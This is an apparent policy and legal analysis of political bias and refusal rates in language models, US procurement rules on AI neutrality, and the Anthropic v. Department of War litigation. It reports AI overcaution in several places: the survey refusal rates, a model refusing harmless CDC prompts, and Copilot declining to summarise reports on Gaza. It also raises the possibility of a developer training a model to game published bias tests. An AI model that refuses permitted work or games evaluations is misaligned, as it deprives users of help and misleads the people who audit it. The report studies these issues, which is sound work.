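The gap did not extend to the other prompts. Models refused 41% of the requests for opinions about each group of jurisdictions. They refused 94% of the violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 92% of those about restrictive ones, and rates that high leave little room for a gap. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 61% of the violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 89% of those about restrictive ones.

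Refusal rates for opinions were equal, but the opinions themselves were not balanced. Both DeepSeek models advised against protesting in every answer they gave about Chinese authorities. Across all models, answers were more likely to discourage protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. The reasoning behind 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments, so discouraging protest didn't always reflect admiration for the government.

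### Why the cause is still unknown

The study has 13,524 responses but covers only ten jurisdictions, which limits what it can show about restrictive laws. Asking about Thailand another thousand times would give a more precise refusal rate for Thailand but wouldn't help predict refusals about Belarus. The small number of jurisdictions is partly why the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is so wide (2.75 to 27.10).

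Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. The five restrictive jurisdictions ranked first to fourth and sixth out of ten by refusal rate. Of the 252 ways to label five of the ten places restrictive, only two would rank the restrictive group at least this high.

But the Board chose restrictive jurisdictions that come up often in debates about content moderation, and they differ from the permissive ones in more than their laws. For example, protesters there face greater danger, and less of the political writing about some of these places is in English. Any of these differences could make a model more cautious.

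Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, states the conclusion more strongly than the study he helped to lead. He writes that "the clear implication" is that the models are somehow reflecting repressive countries' speech restrictions. The Oversight Board itself does not settle on a cause. It suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of the differences, and that later stages of training probably explain the more consistent behaviour.

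Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits that include a promise not to produce rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". That could easily make a model reluctant to write protest flyers, but it doesn't explain why the model would write them against Trump and not against Xi.

A better test of the law's effect would use an invented country. The tester could request a flyer against its president forty times, saying in half the requests that insulting the president is legal there and in the other half that it is a crime. If the model refused mainly in the second case, the law would be the reason, because nothing else had changed. If it treated both alike, the tester could vary the danger to protesters instead. If the developer has released the model's weights from both before and after safety training, researchers could also compare the two versions.

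### What developers find when they test themselves

The model that the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4 is the one Anthropic sells as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had tested it for political bias a few months earlier, and the results look very different from the Board's. In Anthropic's test, the model refused 3% of requests and scored 94% for even-handedness, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%).

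Both sets of results could be right. Anthropic's pairs mostly concern American politics, such as Democratic and Republican health policies, and the company says it did not assess international politics. It also ran Claude with its app's standing instructions, which tell the model to be even-handed. The Board's instructions did not mention even-handedness. The Board tested the underlying model and says it did not simulate what users of the app experience, although the AP news agency, in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), describes the results as the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot. A business that builds on the model without Anthropic's instructions might get results closer to the Board's.

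Anthropic reports refusals separately from even-handedness, which is good practice. Its even-handedness score still combines whether the model gave both sides a helpful answer with whether the two answers were equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself was the grader, but GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time, which reduces the concern about self-grading. The comparison between Claude's even-handedness and GPT-5's is less reliable, because Anthropic tested GPT-5 without a system prompt and acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

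OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did.

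Refusal is one of five kinds of bias in this score, and OpenAI found it rare. But OpenAI counted a refusal only if there was no valid reason for it under its own Model Spec, so a model would still pass if it followed a Spec rule that favoured one side. The sample questions OpenAI published are also requests for explanations, not for the kind of draft that GPT-5 often refused to write for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues.

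OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If, hypothetically, one response in a hundred were about politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased without contradicting the estimate. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to write about politics would want to know the rate among political responses.

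### Testing again when the model changes

The Board and Anthropic both tested particular model versions, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform much like its earlier models on political and other bias, and very rarely refuse harmless requests in that area. But Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Board's, so these results don't show whether Fable 5 would write the flyer about Xi.

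*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's filters also make the model harder for outsiders to test, and that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it. Anyone running paired prompts on Fable 5 should record which model wrote each answer and count a switch to a weaker model as a refusal.

SpeechMap, which tests each major model on thousands of prompts as it comes out, is the most useful source for following changes over time. Its update on the laboratories' rankings reports that Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it didn't, because it refused far more often without reasoning. A tester who tried only one setting would have badly misjudged the other. The extra refusals helped Mistral overtake xAI as the most open developer.

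At about the same time, SpeechMap changed the model that labels chatbots' answers and published an analysis of the effect. A new labeller can make all the chatbots seem stricter even when their answers haven't changed, so testers should keep the old answers and relabel them with the new model.

SpeechMap's prompts also allow comparisons between groups. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports that 10.5% of models complied when asked to argue for outlawing Judaism, and 16.1% when the religion was Hinduism. Hardly any developer would want to close that gap by making models more willing to argue for banning Judaism. A model that refused both requests would get the same neutrality score as one that helped with both as a debating exercise.

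Most of these tests used only English, which is a serious limitation for models used worldwide. Results also vary with where a model was developed. In *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton report that four models developed in China refused or distorted far more of 145 politically sensitive questions than five Western models did. An auditor could translate the same pairs into the languages a model's users speak, have native speakers check that neither side sounds ruder than it did in English, and calculate a separate gap for each language.

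Anthropic and SpeechMap publish their prompts, so anyone can check their work, but a developer could also train a model to do well on exactly those prompts. An auditor should therefore keep some prompt pairs private and be suspicious of a model that is much more balanced on the published pairs than on the private ones.

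## Responding when a government orders neutrality or forbids refusals

An American agency that wants to buy a language model can now ask the seller for paired-prompt test results, which does little harm. But a government that orders a model to be neutral, or to stop refusing, is telling the developer what to say. The developer may have a stronger free-speech claim against that government than any user has against the developer.

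### Whose speech an answer is

A model's answer could count as the developer's speech, because the developer decided how the model should respond. It could also count as the user's speech, for example when the user asks for a flyer and plans to put it up. Sunstein relies instead on readers' rights, and TechFreedom considers the answers obviously protected.

The choice between these views matters more for an order forbidding refusals than for one forbidding criticism. If a state forbade models to criticise its governor, readers would lose the criticism, users would lose help with drafting it, and the developer would lose a choice about its own product, so the order would be suspect whoever the speaker was. If a state forbade models to refuse, users and readers would mostly get more than before, and the developer would be the main loser. The developer would then need to show that refusing was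 its own expressive choice. *Moody* makes that plausible for a written policy but much less so for an accident of training.

The best-known lawsuit over whether chatbot output is protected speech ended without resolving the question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's characters, killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product in claims about its defects, but not in claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher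 court will review the ruling.

EFF filed a brief in *Garcia* arguing that a chatbot's words can reflect human expression, including the choices of its developers and users. That seems right for a satirical poem someone requested, but less obviously so for a sentence that neither the user nor anyone at the company foresaw.

The product view works best when the complaint doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, such as a complaint that the app had no age check. It doesn't work well for orders about opinions. If Missouri fined a company because its chatbot ranked a president last, the fine would depend entirely on what the chatbot said, and calling the chatbot a product wouldn't change that.

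### What federal agencies ask of sellers

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is the main American measure on neutrality. President Trump signed it on 23 July 2025. It covers only models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

Under the order, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily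 see them.

A developer can accept much of the order. The word "intentionally" seems to exclude habits a model picked up from its training text, such as Claude's caution about Xi Jinping. The exception for visible judgments also lets a company comply by disclosing its system prompt or written rules, so it may not have to change the model at all. One complaint in the order is that a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Anyone testing the model with paired prompts would have reported the same fault.

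The definition is less neutral than it sounds. Trump named one dogma, listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts, and named nothing that his own supporters tend to believe. If Congress imposed that definition on every chatbot, a developer could cite *Rosenberger* and *Chiles* to argue that the government was favoring one viewpoint.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into purchasing rules. Russell Vought runs the White House budget office, and lawyers usually call the document M-26-04. Whenever an agency invites offers for a model, it must ask the vendor for four things:

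- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

An agency can ask for more information if it needs to, for instance when the public will use the model. It can request the system prompts, the kinds of answers that the filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask a reseller what filters it has added. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where they can. Agencies should also make the requirements material terms of the contract, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If an agency does so after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, Trump's order makes the vendor pay for removing the model.

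An auditor would want most of these anyway. Vought set no pass mark for bias and did not tell vendors to remove any refusal. Agencies can even ask about changes a vendor made to satisfy "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which would cover both China's content rules and a Colorado law. But the wording leaves out changes that federal officials requested, so a vendor could answer fully without mentioning what Commerce had asked of it. Those requests are what an outsider would find hardest to learn about any other way.

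The memorandum does not cover national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles a large share of federal purchasing, proposed a much stronger clause, under which an AI system "must not refuse" a request on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. It is unclear whether GSA adopted this wording, so a vendor should check the contract it is offered.

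The word "discretionary" would cause problems in practice because it covers nearly all of a refusal policy, including the rules on nerve agents. No statute obliges a developer to refuse most of what its model refuses. It is also hard to say whether a refusal that nobody intended comes from a "policy." The draft is also hard to reconcile with Vought's memorandum, since an agency would have to ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy and then sign a contract exempting the agency from much of it.

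### The government as buyer and as regulator

As a customer, a government can demand terms that it could not impose by law, and two Supreme Court cases mark roughly where that freedom ends.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that barred clinics from giving advice about abortion in federally funded family planning projects. The clinics could still give that advice in separate work paid for with other money. The majority held that the government had chosen what to fund and had not punished anyone for speaking.

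*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad but required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would drive away the prostitutes they worked with. The Court ruled for the groups, six to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. The policy requirement was the second kind, because a group could not profess a belief to get the grant and then disown it outside the programme.

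An agency that buys a writing assistant for its press office can therefore insist that the assistant follow the agency's position on DEI. The press office speaks for the government, and the vendor can sell a different version to everyone else. An agency that refused to buy unless the company also changed its public chatbot or its chief executive stopped criticising federal policy would be much closer to the second case.

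Federal requirements are harder to confine to the government's own use when a vendor sells one model to everybody. If retraining that model costs less than maintaining a separate federal one, the public may end up with the government's preferences although nobody ordered it. A court would probably see that as the vendor's commercial decision. A vendor can prevent this by putting the federal requirements in a system prompt, which is easy to limit to one customer, without changing the model's training.

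Unlike a condition on government purchases, a state law requiring every chatbot to be neutral, or never to refuse a political request, would apply even to companies that had never sold the state anything, so a developer could not avoid it by declining a sale. Such a law would be open to challenge under *Moody*.

### Anthropic's two limits

The government acted as both buyer and regulator in its dispute with Anthropic, so the case matters to other developers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work.

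According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might select a target and launch a strike without a person deciding.

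These were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. If a soldier had broken them, Claude would not have refused for that reason.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough given the consequences of a mistake. He also made the argument publicly in an essay in January and a newspaper interview in February.

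On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs, to make the company provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company dangerous enough to be labeled a supply-chain risk would be an odd one to force into supplying the government.

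Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the official who had written the Department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said, "I think we are very close here."

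Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* notes that this partly explains why the early rulings differed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures on 26 March but did not require anyone to use Claude. She wrote that if the Department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was unwilling to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

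### The August judgment for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without that activity.

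Most of the argument was about the last two points. The government said it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin answered that the Department had worked under the same two limits for two years, had praised Claude and had given the company a top-secret facility clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael's four-page memorandum, written after Hegseth had announced the result, gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

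The government's account of the danger had also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Department had installed it, the government argued that a future version might arrive secretly altered. Lin pointed out that this fear would have remained even if Anthropic had signed, which made it difficult to attribute it to the lack of a signature.

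The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also had to decide whether the government had acted as a buyer. Courts give the government extra latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors, and weigh the speaker's interest against the government's need to run its own operations. Lin held that this latitude covers decisions such as ending a contract or declining to award one, but not a permanent ban at every agency or an order that private companies stop trading with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces her example from March, in which the National Endowment for the Arts could no longer use Claude to design a website. She added that the government would have lost even with the extra latitude, because it had no evidence that such broad measures protected national security.

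The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), EFF, the Cato Institute and two other organisations filed a brief supporting Anthropic's motion.

Lin refused to pause her order for seven days while the government considered its options. The government had appealed the March injunction in April, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The day after the August judgment, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that the government was expected to challenge it too.

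### The September ruling against Anthropic

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. That case concerned only the Department's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. It also involved a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, whereas the law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary".

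Judge Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy about the safe use of AI was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei published the January essay, and acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the term. Katsas thought that Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" were a poor guide to whether the decision was lawful.

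The record partly supports each judge. Michael's memorandum lists both the contract terms and the press coverage among the reasons the risk increased, so it doesn't prove that criticism alone was the cause. Katsas's explanation is believable for the narrow decision to stop buying Claude, because a customer who can't get the terms it wants will often go elsewhere. But it explains the wider measures badly, because a disagreement about autonomous weapons gives the government no reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its payroll department. Those measures were before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit, so the two results can coexist even though the judges disagree about the government's motive.

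In the September ruling, Katsas also counted it in the Department's favour that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But in Lin's account of one such incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 when it refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in Lin's record suggested malice or even carelessness. If an overcautious health filter can support a finding that a supplier is a security risk, vendors have a strong reason to remove refusals from anything they sell to the government. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and says it leaves contractors less certain about what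 counts as a risk.

Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reading of the statute, saying the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

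### What the judges protected

The August judgment concerned retaliation against Anthropic's protected speech, as Guariglia (2026) describes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. Some headlines made it sound broader. The Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026) could leave a reader thinking that the First Amendment protects refusals.

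Lin held that Anthropic was engaged in protected speech when it told the Department and the public its two limits and its practical and moral reasons for them. This protection covers the private emails and meetings as well as Amodei's public statement, but it does not give Anthropic a right to keep the contract while rejecting the Department's terms. Lin said the Department could choose any AI vendor it liked, and Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Department to continue a contract it considered a security risk.

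Neither ruling depended on whether Claude's answers, or a model's refusals to answer, are speech. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's additional argument that the government discriminated against its viewpoint. A developer can cite her judgment if officials punish it for defending its refusal policy, but not as authority for a right to have the policy.

### Terms to accept and terms to contest

The table sets out how a developer might respond to demands like these from an American agency.

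| Demand | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Usage policy, model card, system prompts, bias tests | Accept, but keep the weights private |
| Neutral answers in the version the agency buys | Accept, once the contract says how the agency will test for them |
| No refusals based on the vendor's policies | Negotiate exceptions, or give up the sale |
| Use for any lawful purpose | Negotiate exceptions, or give up the sale |
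| The same changes in the model sold to the public | Contest |
| An end to public criticism of the agency | Contest |
| A ban on other companies dealing with the developer | Contest |

Agencies have some good reasons to want fewer refusals. If a federal library used a model that refused to summarise published reports about the war in Gaza, as Copilot did when El Touny asked, the public would be worse off. A developer shouldn't treat every request to loosen a filter as an attack on its principles.

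A vendor would be unwise to promise that its model will never refuse, because answers vary by chance and a model can decline a request that no policy covers. The contract could instead list the tasks the agency needs, require the model to complete, say, 490 out of 500 test requests before the agency accepts it, and give the vendor ten working days to fix any unwanted refusal found later. The contract should also list any refusals the vendor insists on keeping, such as refusals to help with biological weapons, as agreed exceptions, so that the agency would have little basis for claiming surprise.

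The demands marked "contest" all apply to more than what the agency is buying. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) made this argument for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, relying on the *Alliance for Open Society* case. The panel still ruled against Anthropic, so the argument is safer against a demand about a company's public product or statements than against an exclusion from military supply.

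A developer that rejects a term and also criticises the government should expect officials to say that they acted only because of the rejection. To rebut this, it will need evidence, ideally of a competitor that insisted on similar limits without criticising the government and kept its contract. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. If that agreement contained equivalent limits on surveillance and weapons, Katsas's explanation would be much harder to believe.

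The developer should also make it easy for the agency to switch suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department do so. When Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, Lin cited that offer and the polite tone of the private negotiations as reasons to conclude that their real objection was to the public criticism.
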